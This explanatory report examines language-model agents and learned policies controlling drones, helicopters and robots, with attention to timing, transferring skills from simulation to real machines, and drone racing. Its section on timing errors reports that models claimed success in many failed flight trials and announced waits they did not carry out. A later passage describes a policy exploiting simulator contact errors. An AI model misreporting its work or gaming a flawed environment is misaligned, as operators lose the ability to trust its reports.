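For the payload, Claude calculated a controller with the linear-quadratic method, the direct calculation that the Stanford team used for helicopters. It applied the controller by reading the drone's state and issuing a new command at each turn, and kept the payload steady for 2.15 seconds, just over the 2 seconds required. When juggling, it levelled the drone, sped up before each impact, cut the thrust afterwards and moved back under the ball, making 15 valid hits. GPT-6 Astra also calculated the dynamics of the juggling drone, but made three hits before the ball dropped too low.

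So at least one general model can do the reasoning needed to stabilise a drone, though it did so without time pressure. Claude's median attempt across all 84 RobotWorld tasks took 54 minutes, including setup and waiting. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that pausing the simulation removes a constraint that real robots face.

GPT-6 Astra's attempt at the pendulum also shows that a controller can bring a system under control too late. The pendulum's tip ended only 2.45 centimetres from its target position. But it was outside the 20-centimetre tolerance when checking began, half a second into the task, and the final steady period lasted 0.565 seconds instead of the required one second.

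In RobotWorld, the models had to issue every command themselves because the researchers had disabled the option to run a control program. With that option, a model could write its calculation as code that runs at full speed. The Embodied First Exam showed that general agents already do this when a task runs in real time.

### A fast controller under a slow planner

The usual remedy is for a fast controller to keep the aircraft stable while the slower language model decides where to go. Certified autopilots divide the work with human pilots in a similar way.

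With Sissingh's autopilot rule running, a disturbance to the R-4B halves every 3 seconds instead of doubling every 5. The disturbance therefore shrinks to about 45% of its original size during a 3.5-second wait for the model.

How much of the work to give the model is a separate choice. Yuan, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Generation LLM for UAV*, describe five levels. At the first, the model only turns a pilot's request into structured information about the mission. At the second, it also plans the route between stops, and at the third, the detailed path around restricted airspace. At the fourth, it coordinates the control systems, and at the fifth, it acts as the autopilot. Their own system used the model only at the first level and left planning and control to conventional algorithms, because they judged the language models of the time too limited for safety-critical flying.

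Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) placed their system on the fourth level in *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*. The model issues commands such as "take off" or "go to this location" through MAVLink, a common messaging standard for drones. The drone's own autopilot software carries out these commands and stabilises the aircraft hundreds of times a second, whether or not the model responds.

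The researchers ran each mission five times with each of eleven model set-ups, in simulations of two widely used autopilots, ArduPilot and PX4. Separate software judged success from the flight data and command records, so a model couldn't pass just by reporting success. Six of the missions were ordinary jobs, such as flying a square, returning to the launch point or changing a setting. With ArduPilot, eight of the eleven set-ups completed at least 90% of these, and the weakest completed 76%. With PX4, seven completed at least 90%, and the weakest completed 60%.

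These results are much better than the models' results in DroneCATS, but the comparison makes them look better than they are. Most of the missions gave the model distances or coordinates, and none required it to follow a moving object by camera.

The strongest evidence for the division comes from a survey flight of almost 38 minutes. The program that had started the mission disappeared for four minutes, but the drone kept flying and finished the survey. That program was a simple script, but the result would be the same whatever program had started the mission, because the flight plan was already on the autopilot. When a language model had to supervise the same kind of mission, only three of nine attempts succeeded.

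The same principle works between language models. In DroneCATS, Park and colleagues had Gemini 3.7 Flash control four drones at once, and it succeeded in 50% of episodes. When it only gave written orders and a faster model flew each drone, the success rate rose to 93.3%. When a frontier model controlled the drones directly, the fleet moved about eight times a minute, because each step waited about 7 seconds for one model to choose all four actions. When separate models flew the drones under its orders, the fleet moved 29 times a minute.

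### Timing errors that remain

Even when the drone is stabilised, the model can time its actions poorly. One of Ramos Silva and Burke's missions was to climb to 20 metres, hover for about ten seconds and land. In 110 simulated flights, the hover lasted from 1.1 to 26.7 seconds, and in only 26 was it within two seconds of the requested time. All 110 count as successes because the scoring checked the height and the landing but not the duration.

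The models had no clock and no command for waiting. They could let time pass only by making another request, such as reading the altitude again, so the length of the hover depended on how many requests they made and how long each took. Some announced a ten-second wait but sent the landing command in the same message. On real drones, telling the model to keep checking until the time was up stopped it from landing early, but one five-second hover lasted 41.3 seconds. A "wait ten seconds" command would fix most of these timing problems.

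A more dangerous error was to treat an accepted command as a completed one. In the most common type of failure, which occurred in 20 trials, the model sent its next command before the drone had reached the previous command's destination. It reported all 20 trials as successes. Across the whole study, which included two safety missions and some smaller groups of models, models reported success in 62 of 123 failed trials. In 30 of those 62, they were repeating a false success message from the researchers' software.

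Long deliberation can also prevent a flight from starting. During real flights in a netted cage, DeepSeek V4 Pro completed its task only on the fifth attempt. In three of the four earlier attempts, it took too long and missed one drone's short launch window. In the other, a safety timer cancelled the flight 40 seconds after the go-ahead because the drone was still on the ground. This delay is only a nuisance with a small drone, but a helicopter waiting to cross a busy runway has to move when the controller clears it.

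### Emergencies

In routine flight, a few seconds' delay in choosing the next destination is usually harmless because the aircraft can hover, circle or continue on course. An emergency may not leave that much time. None of these studies tested whether a model could cope when part of the aircraft fails in flight, so we can only infer how well the division would work in an emergency.

The easiest emergencies have a known sign and a known response. If a helicopter's engine fails, a program can lower the collective within a fraction of a second, and it must do so without waiting for a language model. The helicopter would then need a controller for the glide and landing, like the one the Stanford team built. Once the glide is steady, the language model could help choose a field to land in, if it answers while that field is still within reach.

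Reacting in time is harder when the failure makes the fast controller itself wrong. A controller tuned for an undamaged helicopter uses the pedals to turn the nose. If the tail rotor stops, it may keep applying more pedal with no effect. A language model might have learned from the manual that reducing engine power also reduces the torque spinning the helicopter. If the aircraft already has a controller for descending without power, the model only has to select it, which might take a few seconds. Without one, the agent would have to write or train a new controller while the helicopter spins. GPT-6 Astra successfully revised its badminton program in the Embodied First Exam, but did so during pauses in play.

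A controller that adapts by itself could avoid waiting for the language model, but the ones Helder and colleagues tested learned too slowly for an aircraft as unstable as the R-4B. A faster language model would help with selecting an existing response, but a new response also takes time to test, and trying an untested controller in a falling aircraft is risky.

The more practical approach is to do the slow work before take-off. An agent can spend hours in a simulator developing controllers for a failed engine, a stuck pedal or a shifted load, along with quick tests for recognising each failure. In flight, a fast program can use those tests to choose a controller. This covers only the failures somebody thought to simulate, and each controller's quality depends on how accurately the simulator models the failure.

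## Why do skills that work in simulation fail on the real machine?

A controller trained in a simulator has flown only the simulated aircraft. The real one differs in many small ways, and it is hard to know in advance which will matter. The 2026 measurements in this section come from robot arms, a surgical robot and small motorised machines. They show how a skill learned in simulation can fail on a real machine, but performance could drop more or less on a helicopter.

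### Physics the simulator gets wrong

Helder and colleagues' Bo 105 model left out ground effect, the extra lift a rotor gets close to the ground because its downwash can't escape freely. A controller that learned to land in that model would use too much collective in the last few metres, so the real helicopter would float above the pad. This error is fairly harmless, because a controller that measures its height can lower the collective a little more.

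Vortex ring state is more dangerous. A helicopter that descends steeply under power can sink into the air it has just pushed down. Some of that air then circulates like a smoke ring, up around the blade tips and back down through the rotor, and the rotor loses lift. Raising the collective normally slows a descent, but here it tends to strengthen the ring. The pilot has to fly forwards or sideways out of the disturbed air.

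The simplest textbook formula for rotor lift assumes that all the air passes through the rotor in one direction. In a vortex ring, air flows both ways, so the formula doesn't apply, but a simulator may still use it to calculate lift. A controller trained in that simulator could learn that the quickest way to land is to drop straight down and pull hard on the collective at the end, because this would work in every simulated landing. Landing a real helicopter this way could kill everyone aboard.

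In *RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026), every early design failed on the real course because the simulator's physics was wrong. Coding agents designed small robots out of snap-together bricks, motors and 3D-printed parts to cross obstacles such as ramps and gaps. Fifteen designs passed in the first simulator, which used public data about the parts, but none crossed the real course in 44 tries. Tyres gripped less than in the simulator, long frames sagged and joints pulled apart. One type of connecting pin held less than a fifth of the turning force that the researchers had assumed. The robots ran fixed, timed programs with no sensors to correct them, so a controller that reacted to sensor readings would probably have coped with some of the errors.

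### Noisy sensors and late controls

Sissingh's autopilot rule for the R-4B multiplies the helicopter's tilt by 0.12 and its rate of tilting by 0.13. Suppose a controller applies the rule 50 times a second and calculates the rate by subtracting each tilt reading from the next. If one reading is wrong by 0.1 degrees, the first part of the rule adds a false correction of only 0.012 degrees. The second part adds much more:

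false rate = 0.1° ÷ 0.02 s = 5° per second

false correction = 0.13 × 5 = 0.65° of rotor tilt

The sensor error produces a control movement more than six times its size. Training with perfect sensors does not teach a controller to limit this effect. Vibration makes the problem worse, because a two-bladed rotor turning 500 times a minute shakes the airframe about 17 times a second.

Averaging the last ten readings would remove much of the noise, but the average describes the aircraft as it was about 0.09 seconds ago. The motors that move the controls add more delay. A correction that arrives a quarter of a swing late adds to the swing, so the harm depends on how quickly the aircraft swings. For the R-4B, a quarter of a swing takes 4 seconds, so a delay of a tenth of a second hardly matters. For a small drone that rocks twice a second, it takes an eighth of a second, and the delay from averaging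 alone is most of that.

Tests of a surgical robot show how much imprecise movement can hurt performance. *SimRetract* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used only simulated demonstrations to train a robot arm to take over a retractor, the hooked metal tool that holds a wound open, from a surgeon's hand. The researchers then removed parts of their method one at a time and tested each version 50 times in simulation and 50 times on a real arm beside a model abdomen.

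| Version of the policy | Grasped in simulation | Grasped on the real robot | Wound stayed open as the surgeon had set it (real robot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 94% | 90% | 78% |
| Without smooth movements | 86% | 54% | 42% |
| Without a straight final approach | 84% | 68% | 36% |
| Without practice at recovering | 80% | 78% | 34% |
| Without hiding the background | 88% | 22% | 12% |

The policy plans two seconds of movement at a time, so an arm that makes a sharp turn can overshoot before the policy can use the next camera image to correct it. Removing the smooth movements lowered performance by 8 points in simulation and 36 on the real robot. Removing the straight final approach, which gives the arm room to line up before it touches anything, lowered performance by 10 points in simulation and 22 on the real robot. Wang and colleagues think that errors in perception and in the arm's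 response pushed the real movements off the paths seen in training.

### Wear and loading

A helicopter gets lighter as it burns fuel, and its centre of gravity moves when a passenger changes seats. The Stanford team found that even added sensors can shift the balance. Over months, linkages loosen and dust wears the blades. A simulator usually models one aircraft in good condition, with whatever load someone entered.

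A skill learned in simulation can fail on the real machine because the simulator has one object's weight wrong. In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) built a detailed simulated copy of a real SO-101, a 3D-printed robot arm that costs about $120 to $150 in parts. One task is to put objects in a plastic bin without moving the bin more than half an inch. The real bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm easily knocked it out of place. GR00T N1.7, a vision-language-action model, put a single object in the bin in nine of nine simulated episodes but only three of nine real ones. Hickok attributes most of the poor real results on these tasks to the bin's weight.

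### Unfamiliar scenes

Software normally blacks out everything except the retractor in the surgical robot's camera images. Without this mask, the grasping rate fell by 6 percentage points in simulation and by 68 on the real robot. A team that tested only in simulation would have concluded that the mask mattered little.

The likely reason is that the simulated test scenes looked like the training scenes, while the real operating table had drapes, lighting and clutter that were absent from training. Snow, low sun or dust blown up by the rotor could cause the same trouble for a helicopter that lands by camera, but not for a hover controller that uses only motion sensors and satellite positioning.

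Masking works for the retractor because the designers knew that nothing else in the picture mattered for the grasp. Masking is harder for a helicopter landing in a field, where a wire or fence at the edge of the picture may be the most important thing in it.

### Small errors that build up over a long task

Surgeons treat some strokes by threading a thin guidewire through the blood vessels towards the clot. In *Clinician-AI Collaboration in Endovascular Neurointerventions*, Fischer, Robertshaw and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in simulation to steer the wire with a robot. The wire reached the target artery in 81% of runs in a simulation of one patient's vessels, but in only 23% of 200 runs in a 3D-printed model of the same vessels.

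When the policy reached the target in the printed model, its median time was 60 seconds, compared with 64 for clinicians steering the same robot by remote control. But it usually steered only part of the way. The route was about 425 millimetres long, while most earlier studies stopped after roughly 250. Fischer and colleagues suggest that small errors in control, tracking and the simulator added up along the way, though they didn't test this explanation separately.

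The arithmetic makes it plausible. If a route has ten stages and each must succeed, then

chance of finishing = (chance of passing one stage)¹⁰

An 81% chance of finishing requires about 98% at each stage, and a 23% chance requires about 86%. A loss of 12 points per stage therefore becomes a loss of 58 points overall. (The ten stages are only an illustration, and real stages are unlikely to be equally hard or independent.)

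Clinicians could make up for the policy's failures by sharing control with it, and in most of these arrangements between 92% and 97% of runs succeeded. But the policy added little, because clinicians succeeded in 95% of runs when they steered the robot without it and 100% when they moved the wire by hand. When the clinician rotated the wire and the policy pushed it forward, only 38% of runs succeeded. The policy sometimes pushed before the clinician had finished turning, which trapped the wire in the wrong branch. A helicopter's collective and pedals depend on each other in much the same way, so giving one to a human and the other to a policy could be worse than letting either control both.

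Position errors also build up in flight. A helicopter that loses satellite positioning can estimate where it is by adding up its measured accelerations. If the sensor is wrong by a constant 0.01 metres per second squared, the position estimate is off by half a metre after 10 seconds and by 18 metres after a minute.

A policy handles accumulated errors better if its training includes examples of recovering from them. Wang and colleagues knocked their simulated arm off course partway through a movement and recorded the correction. They added 1,000 of these episodes to 500 ordinary ones. This raised the real robot's grasping rate from 78% to 90%, and the share of handovers that kept the wound open from 34% to 78%.

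### How far simulated scores predict real ones

Hickok tested five systems in simulation and on the real SO-101 arm, with objects placed in the same 45 arrangements in each. None of the systems had trained on real data from that set-up. Four were vision-language-action models. The fifth was an agent in which OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol wrote code to control the arm and used Galaxea 0.5, one of the other four, for grasping.

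| System | Simulation | Real arm | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 84% | 64% | 20 |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% | 13 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% | 31 |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% | 31 |
| MolmoAct2 | 24% | 16% | 9 |

The simulator was a good guide to which systems were better, since they finished in the same order in both tests. The order of the last three is less certain, because they had 11, 8 and 7 successes on the real arm and could easily change places in a repeat.

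The simulator was a poor guide to how often the models would fail on the real arm. Galaxea had 80% as many successes on the real arm as in simulation, and π0.5 had 36%, so a fixed discount would not correct the simulated scores. Such a simulator could help an engineer choose between two helicopter controllers, but deciding whether either is safe enough for passengers requires knowing the actual failure rate.

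The agent's score also depended heavily on how it controlled the arm. Hickok compared the options on 60 simulated episodes.

| Who controls the arm | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, choosing each movement directly | 35% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, writing code that locates objects and moves the arm | 67% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, writing code and handing grasping to Galaxea 0.5 | 85% |
| Galaxea 0.5 alone | 53% |

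Half of these episodes had been especially hard for the learned policies, which lowers Galaxea's score. On the other half, Galaxea alone and the combination both succeeded 93% of the time. On the hard half, the combination succeeded 77% of the time and Galaxea alone 13%. When the agent chose each movement directly, it got a single object into the bin in only one of 12 episodes, mostly because it had trouble grasping.

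On the real arm, the combination succeeded 29 times and Galaxea alone 24, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the agent's 16 failures there, five came from knocking the light bin and most of the others from disturbing a neighbouring object or placing the target badly. It never picked the wrong object, so its knowledge of what to do transferred to the real arm better than its skill at doing it. Its median attempt took 197 seconds, compared with 38 for Galaxea, and the arm stood still while the model computed.

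Skills may transfer better from a simulator built for one workspace. In *Agentic RSR* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an agent reconstructed 18 real workspaces from video, and a coding agent then developed a control program for one task in each. The programs completed 10 of the 18 tasks in simulation, and 8 of those 10 on the real robot. With only ten tasks, the underlying rate of transfer could be anywhere from about 45% to 97%. The agent could also look again and retry on the real robot, so the result doesn't show how often an unchanged movement would transfer.

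*Splat2Act* (Ye, Jaganathan and colleagues, 2026) found hardly any gap between simulated and real success rates. The researchers scanned an office with a phone, built a simulated copy, and trained two policies to pick up objects in it with a wheeled robot. One policy succeeded in 66.7% of simulated episodes and 63.9% of real attempts. The other succeeded in 50.0% of simulated episodes and 58.3% of real attempts. Each policy was tested in only 12 simulated episodes, so a single episode changes its simulated success rate by about 8 percentage points, as much as the larger of the two differences.

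The match was close even though the simulator was inaccurate, because its errors roughly cancelled out. Ye and colleagues noticed that the real robot extended its arm and placed its gripper less precisely than the simulated one. But the real gripper bent on contact, and its rubber fingertips had more friction than the simulator assumed, so a bad grasp often held anyway. Ground effect gives a helicopter a little help of this kind by cushioning its descent, but the helicopter gets none in a vortex ring.

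### Varying the simulator

Domain randomisation trains a policy in many versions of the simulator instead of one. The aim is to find the policy that maximises

E[total reward in simulator ξ]

Here ξ is one set of conditions, such as a 200-kilogram load, a 15-knot wind and a control delay of 0.04 seconds, and E is the average over the range of conditions. If the real helicopter's conditions fall within that range, training has already covered similar ones.

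This requires a correct guess about what varies. Training with a million combinations of load and wind would not prepare a policy for a vortex ring if every version used the same wrong formula for lift. Fischer and colleagues trained the guidewire policy on randomly stretched and rotated vessels and tuned how the wire interacted with the vessel walls, but its performance still fell from 81% to 23%. Most of Hickok's training episodes varied the lighting, camera, background and colour of the robot, but the weight of a bin caused much of the trouble.

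Even when designers guess correctly what to vary in training, this can protect some policies more than others. Hickok gave nine policies the same varied training data and tested them in simulation with backgrounds and robot colours absent from that data. Galaxea 0.5's overall success rate held steady, while LaWAM's fell from 39% to 18%.

If the range is very wide, the policy has to move cautiously enough to suit every possible load and delay, even if the real helicopter is lightly loaded and responds quickly. The simulator can also become harder to fly than the real aircraft, and then a low score in simulation is weak evidence of how the policy would perform on the real one. Engineers need measurements to know how wide to make the range.

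### Rebuilding the simulator from measurements

After their first 15 robots failed, Nehme and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 improve the simulator. The agent asked for bench tests, such as tilting a board until a tyre slipped and hanging bricks from a joint until it gave way. It then compared videos of real runs with simulations of the same runs and added missing effects, including joints that peel apart and a battery that weakens under load. The agent judged each change itself and kept it only if the simulator then reproduced the outcomes in both the videos used for fitting and videos it had not used.

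The rebuilt simulator correctly predicted 35 of 38 real runs, including 9 of the 10 set aside for checking. It did less well on new designs, which can fail in ways that the old videos never showed. Of the designs that passed in simulation, 73% also crossed the real course at the two easier difficulty levels, and 66% did across all three.

The researchers therefore sent video of each failure at the easier levels to the agent that had designed the robot. The agent could change the simulator only if the change reproduced the real failure. In one case, spoked wheels that crossed a set of bumps in simulation spun uselessly against a real ridge. The agent lowered the simulated friction until the design failed in the same way, then designed a robot that could cross. After one round of redesign, 93% of the designs at these levels worked in reality. This is a generous measure, because a robot needed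 to succeed only once in up to three tries.

Video helps most when it shows something moving. In Agentic RSR, the agent could match the shapes and colours of a workspace from video, but it had to guess physical properties such as the objects' weight. Li and colleagues call these guesses hypotheses rather than measurements. Similarly, a video of a parked helicopter would not show how its rotor behaves in a steep descent.

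A rebuilt simulator may also be useful only for the place where it was made. In a laboratory outside their training, the two Splat2Act policies succeeded in only 22% to 33% of attempts. Practice in a different place can even lower the success rate. In simulation, one policy succeeded in 40% of office tasks after practising on a wide range of objects in the office, but only 15% after further practice in a conference room.

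For a helicopter, the equivalent is system identification from recorded flights, which works best for maneuvers that pilots are willing to record. Pilots routinely record normal hovers and climbs, but they don't routinely enter a vortex ring near the ground or lose the tail rotor on purpose. The simulator will therefore tend to be least accurate in the emergencies where the controller depends on it most.

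### Adapting during the flight

A controller can also correct its model of the aircraft as it flies. Suppose it expects a helicopter to weigh 1,000 kilograms and sets the collective for 11,000 newtons of lift. It predicts an upward acceleration of

11,000 ÷ 1,000 − 9.8 = 1.2 metres per second squared

but measures only 0.2. A helicopter that weighed 1,100 kilograms would accelerate at this rate, so the controller could revise its estimate of the weight and use more collective from then on. This needs no advance measurement of the load.

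A 1,000-kilogram helicopter whose rotor produced only 10,000 newtons would also accelerate at 0.2 metres per second squared. Ice on the blades could reduce the lift this much, and the lift might keep falling. A controller designed to estimate only weight would overestimate the weight and continue the flight. To tell ice from extra load, it needs both possibilities in its model and further evidence, such as how the lift changes over the next minute.

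A controller needs time to adapt, which was the problem with Helder and colleagues' controllers, and it also needs the helicopter to move. A steady hover reveals little about how the helicopter responds to a large control input, so the controller has to disturb the aircraft to find out.

### Practising on the real machine

The most direct remedy is to continue learning on the real machine, as the Stanford team did between helicopter flights. This requires no guesses about the physics, because the agent learns from how the machine actually behaves. But each attempt takes time and can damage the machine. Nehme and colleagues estimate that building, repairing and testing their 135 small robots took 240 hours, even though a broken one needs only new bricks.

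Cautious early flights in a real helicopter produce data about gentle flying, which the simulator probably modelled well already. The agent can't simply collect the data it lacks about rougher flying, because each step towards it needs a controller that can fly that step without crashing.

Recordings from a real machine can make practice in a simulator more reliable. In *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience*, Yu, Huey and colleagues (2026) began with policies that had learned eight tasks from recordings of a real robot hand. They improved these policies in simulation, but allowed only actions that the original policy could already produce, plus small corrections. Average success on the real hand rose from 37.8% to 89.9%. When they let a policy learn freely in the simulator, it learned to push a ball by striking the table hard and trapping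 the ball, a method that relied on errors in the simulated contact.

This method can only build on what the recordings contain. A policy that had learned to grasp bottles could adapt to picking up a carrot, with success rising from 22% to 67%, because some of its bottle grasps were already narrow pinches, but a policy that had only grasped cups could not adapt. For one task, Yu and colleagues added 40 recordings to a set of 70 and found that recordings of recoveries helped more than recordings of perfect grasps. The improved policy succeeded on the real hand 40% of the time when the extra recordings showed more perfect grasps, and every time when they showed the hand missing or dropping the object and then recovering. Using this method for a helicopter would require recordings of pilots getting into trouble and recovering.

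## Where has training in simulation carried over to real machines?

The clearest successes are in drone racing, where small aircraft with four rotors fly through a series of gates at up to about 100 kilometres per hour. Policies trained mostly in simulation have beaten human champions on real tracks.

### Swift, the first drone to beat champions

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes a drone called Swift that raced three human champions. Each race was three laps of a 75-metre track with seven gates. The pilots had a week to practise on the track.

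Swift's policy learned the track in simulation in 50 minutes on one workstation. The reward gave points for getting closer to the next gate, keeping it in the camera's view and moving the controls smoothly, and it deducted points for a crash. Kaufmann and colleagues expected a policy trained only this way to fly badly on the real track, so they corrected the simulator first:

1. They flew the drone round the real track with the first policy, while external cameras measured exactly where it was.
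2. From about 50 seconds of these flights, they worked out how the drone's real movements differed from the simulated ones. They also worked out how far the drone's own sensors misjudged its position.
3. They added both kinds of error to the simulator and trained the policy further.
4. They raced with the new policy, which used only the drone's own sensors.

The errors in the drone's movement were mostly the same each time, so the researchers could add a fixed correction for each situation, much as the Stanford team did for its aerobatic helicopter. The errors in the drone's estimated position were more random, so the simulator generated new errors that followed the recorded pattern.

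This correction seems to have been essential. In simulated tests with either realistic aerodynamics or noisy position estimates, three other methods, including a policy trained with domain randomisation, couldn't complete a single lap. The comparison was a little unfair, because only Swift had learned from real data. The other methods improved when the researchers gave them the recorded sensor errors, but Swift was still the only one to finish reliably.

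Swift won 15 of its 25 races and set the fastest time by half a second. It lost four races by hitting its opponent, four by hitting a gate and two by being slower. It therefore lost about a third of its races to collisions, a rate a racing team can tolerate.

Kaufmann and colleagues note that Swift always flew for the fastest expected time, whether it was ahead or behind, while a human pilot with a clear lead can slow down to avoid a crash. Human pilots can also hit something at full speed and carry on if the drone still works, but Swift was not trained to recover from a crash. It also depended on the track looking as it had in training, so a change in lighting could make it fail.

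The policy did only part of the flying. It chose the total thrust and how fast the drone should rotate, as human racers do, and a conventional controller turned those choices into motor commands. Other conventional software estimated the drone's position from camera images and motion sensor readings.

### Abu Dhabi, 2025

Swift's developers relied on external cameras to correct their simulator, and most places don't have them. The organisers of a race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 banned such cameras and didn't let teams measure the track precisely. Each autonomous drone had one camera and a motion sensor.

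A team from Delft University of Technology won. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's policy as a very small neural network that sent commands to the motors 500 times a second, with no conventional controller in between. Conventional software still estimated the drone's position.

The Delft drone beat three human world champions in a knockout contest. It finished its quarter-final in 17.18 seconds and its semi-final in 16.59, and neither opponent recorded a time. In the final, neither the drone nor the human pilot recorded a time. Two of the three pilots finished other heats in 19.7 to 24.1 seconds, so the drone was clearly faster. But three heats are too few to show how often it would finish, and two of the other autonomous drones in the quarter-finals recorded no time.

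The team's other flights give better evidence about reliability. Bahnam and colleagues trained several policies, some fast and some cautious. The most reliable one took about 23 seconds to fly the two laps and succeeded in 38 of 43 flights, or 88%. The team attributes most of the failures to hardware faults or to work still in development. That is a fair defence of the policy, but a passenger's safety would also depend on the hardware.

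The team also flew each policy 100 times in simulation, varying the physics by up to 30%, and each succeeded in about 90% of its flights. The simulated times were close to the real ones, but the simulated crash rates predicted the real ones less well. The simulator didn't reproduce the real drone's errors in estimating its position by camera, some of which caused crashes. Hickok's simulated robot arm had the same weakness.

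People also had to keep the drone's software matched to its hardware. The camera sat on a flexible mount, so a crash or repair could change its angle. When it did, the team flew the track with one of the safer policies and calculated the new angle by comparing where the gates appeared in the images with where they should have been.

Human pilots still win some of these races. *On Your Own* (2025) reports another race flown without external measuring equipment, in which the human's best lap took 5.04 seconds and the drone's took 5.60.

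### What happens on a new track

A racing policy can fail completely if the gates move. In *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, Green, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested policies that had each trained on a single track, and their success rate on unfamiliar simulated tracks was zero. One policy crashed when the researchers added a gate along the path it already flew, which suggests that it had memorised the path instead of learning to fly through gates. Most human pilots can complete a new track on the first attempt without crashing.

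Green and colleagues trained a more general policy by training it on many tracks at once. A program generated the tracks by placing gates along smooth curves so that a drone could fly them. When the policy stopped improving on a track, the program was likely to replace that track with a new one. It made about 3,000 such replacements during training.

The resulting policy succeeded on 69.8% of unfamiliar simulated tracks, compared with 2.4% for the best earlier method. It also completed all four real tracks the researchers tried it on, with lap times only about 7% longer than in simulation. But its simulated laps took about 15% longer than those of policies trained specifically for each track.

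This is a large improvement, but every track still only involved flying the same kind of drone through gates. The policy didn't have to land, carry a load or cope with a broken motor. Failing on three in ten new tracks is also a lot when, as Green and colleagues note, a single crash at racing speed often destroys the drone.

### How engineers prepare a small drone for transfer

Two further projects from 2026 show how much measurement can go into a policy that works on its first real flight. In *How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless*, Gräfe, Scherer and colleagues (2026) used an infrared sensor to measure the motor speeds of a drone weighing about 40 grams, and a scale to measure its thrust. To find out how easily the drone rotates, they briefly spun it in flight, then switched back to a stabilising controller before it could crash.

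The resulting simulator predicted the drone's motion well for about a fifth of a second, after which the errors grew. A policy doesn't need perfect long-range predictions, because it constantly gets new sensor readings, but the remaining errors still mattered. The researchers trained the same kind of hover policy with different amounts of domain randomisation, then tested each on the real drone without further training.

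| Controller | Average distance from the hover point |
|---|---|
| Learned, physics not varied | 285 mm |
| Learned, physics varied by half the standard amount | 100 mm |
| Learned, physics varied by the standard amount | 43 mm |
| Learned, physics varied by 1.5 times the standard amount | 71 mm |
| The drone's own conventional controller | 28 mm |

The standard amount of variation changed the drone's weight by up to 10% and its motor thrust by up to 20%. Even the policy trained without variation kept the drone level, but the drone hovered at the wrong height, probably because the simulated weight or thrust was slightly off. Too much variation also made the policy less precise.

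The drone's ordinary controller was the most accurate. Learning was more useful for acrobatics, where the drone performed a double backflip while moving only 1.8 metres up or down.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *E2E-Fly*, used similar measurements for two larger drones. To measure delay, they gave the real drone a sudden command to rotate and timed its response. The communication delay was about 90 milliseconds when a computer on the ground ran the policy, and under 30 milliseconds when the computer was on board. They added the same delays to the simulator, and warn that a policy trained without them can make the real drone oscillate or lose control.

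They then tested each policy in stages, and it first had to work in a second simulator. For risky tasks, a real drone could fly in an empty room while the policy received computer-generated images of obstacles, so a mistake wouldn't cause a collision. During real flights, a separate program could return the drone to a steady hover if something went wrong.

Sun and colleagues report that policies for six tasks, including landing by camera and racing among obstacles, worked on a real drone without further training. Unlike Gräfe and colleagues, they didn't need to vary the drone's weight or thrust during training. They credit accurate measurement, but the type of command probably also helped. Their policies commanded thrust and rotation rate, and conventional software converted these into motor commands and adjusted for differences in thrust. Gräfe and colleagues' policies commanded the motors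 directly, so nothing else would correct an error in the motor model.

### An aeroplane that received its data too slowly

Even when a simulator's physics is good enough, a policy can fail on the real aircraft because the aircraft's software supplies information differently from the simulator. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko, 2026) describes this problem in a 2.9-kilogram model aeroplane designed to intercept other drones. The policy directly controls the throttle and the moving surfaces on the wings and tail, using information from the aeroplane's own sensors and from a program that finds the target in camera images.

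In training, the policy received flight data 40 to 50 times a second, but on early test flights the data arrived only 10 to 20 times a second. At 25 metres per second, a typical speed, the aeroplane travels half a metre between readings at 50 readings a second and 2.5 metres at 10. The researchers describe matching the data rates in training and flight as one of the main lessons of the project. Poor target detection also made the early flights difficult.

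A clock caused a similar failure. The policy received the time since the start of each pursuit, which was always short in training. In real flight, the program kept running while a human pilot switched its control of the aeroplane on and off, so the clock reached values that had never occurred in training and the policy's behaviour became unpredictable. The researchers removed the clock from the policy's inputs. Both faults were easy to fix once found, but modelling the wings more accurately wouldn't have revealed either.

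The researchers began with imaginary targets to separate flying problems from vision problems. Software added a target to the policy's input, so the aeroplane could chase it without detecting anything.

| Target | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Imaginary, stationary | 5 of 6 |
| Imaginary, moving | 4 of 8 |
| Real aeroplane | 3 of 6 |

The attempts against a real aeroplane are harder to score, because human pilots took over to prevent a collision. The researchers estimate from the video that the two aircraft came within about 3, 6 and 8 metres of each other in the three successes, and possibly closer. In simulation, only 3 metres or less counted as an interception. In one of the failures, the vision program had locked onto a bird or another aircraft, which the human operators also mistook for the target.

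The policy flew the real aeroplane despite some large errors in the simulated physics. The researchers based their model on three test flights, and it matched the recordings only moderately well. After the real flights, they found a bug that had made turning about twice as hard in training as it should have been. The policy may have coped with these errors because training had varied the aircraft's properties by up to 30%. It also swung the rudder from side to side, and the researchers could not establish why. They trained more than 120 policies and report in detail only on the one that succeeded in real flight.

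### From walking robots to a fighter jet

Walking robots made the move from simulation to reality before Swift did. In 2019, researchers at ETH Zurich recorded how the motors of ANYmal, a four-legged robot, responded to commands, and added a model of that response to their simulator. The real robot could then walk using policies trained in the simulator. DrEureka showed that language models can do some of the work of transferring policies from simulation to real robots. A walking robot can often get up and try again after a fall, so mistakes during testing are less serious.

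The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force modified to test experimental flight software. In April 2024, DARPA, the US defence research agency, announced that machine-learning agents had flown it in practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. These agents were trained for air combat and weren't general AI agents. Safety pilots were aboard the X-62A throughout and could switch the agents off, but DARPA said they never had to during the dogfights.

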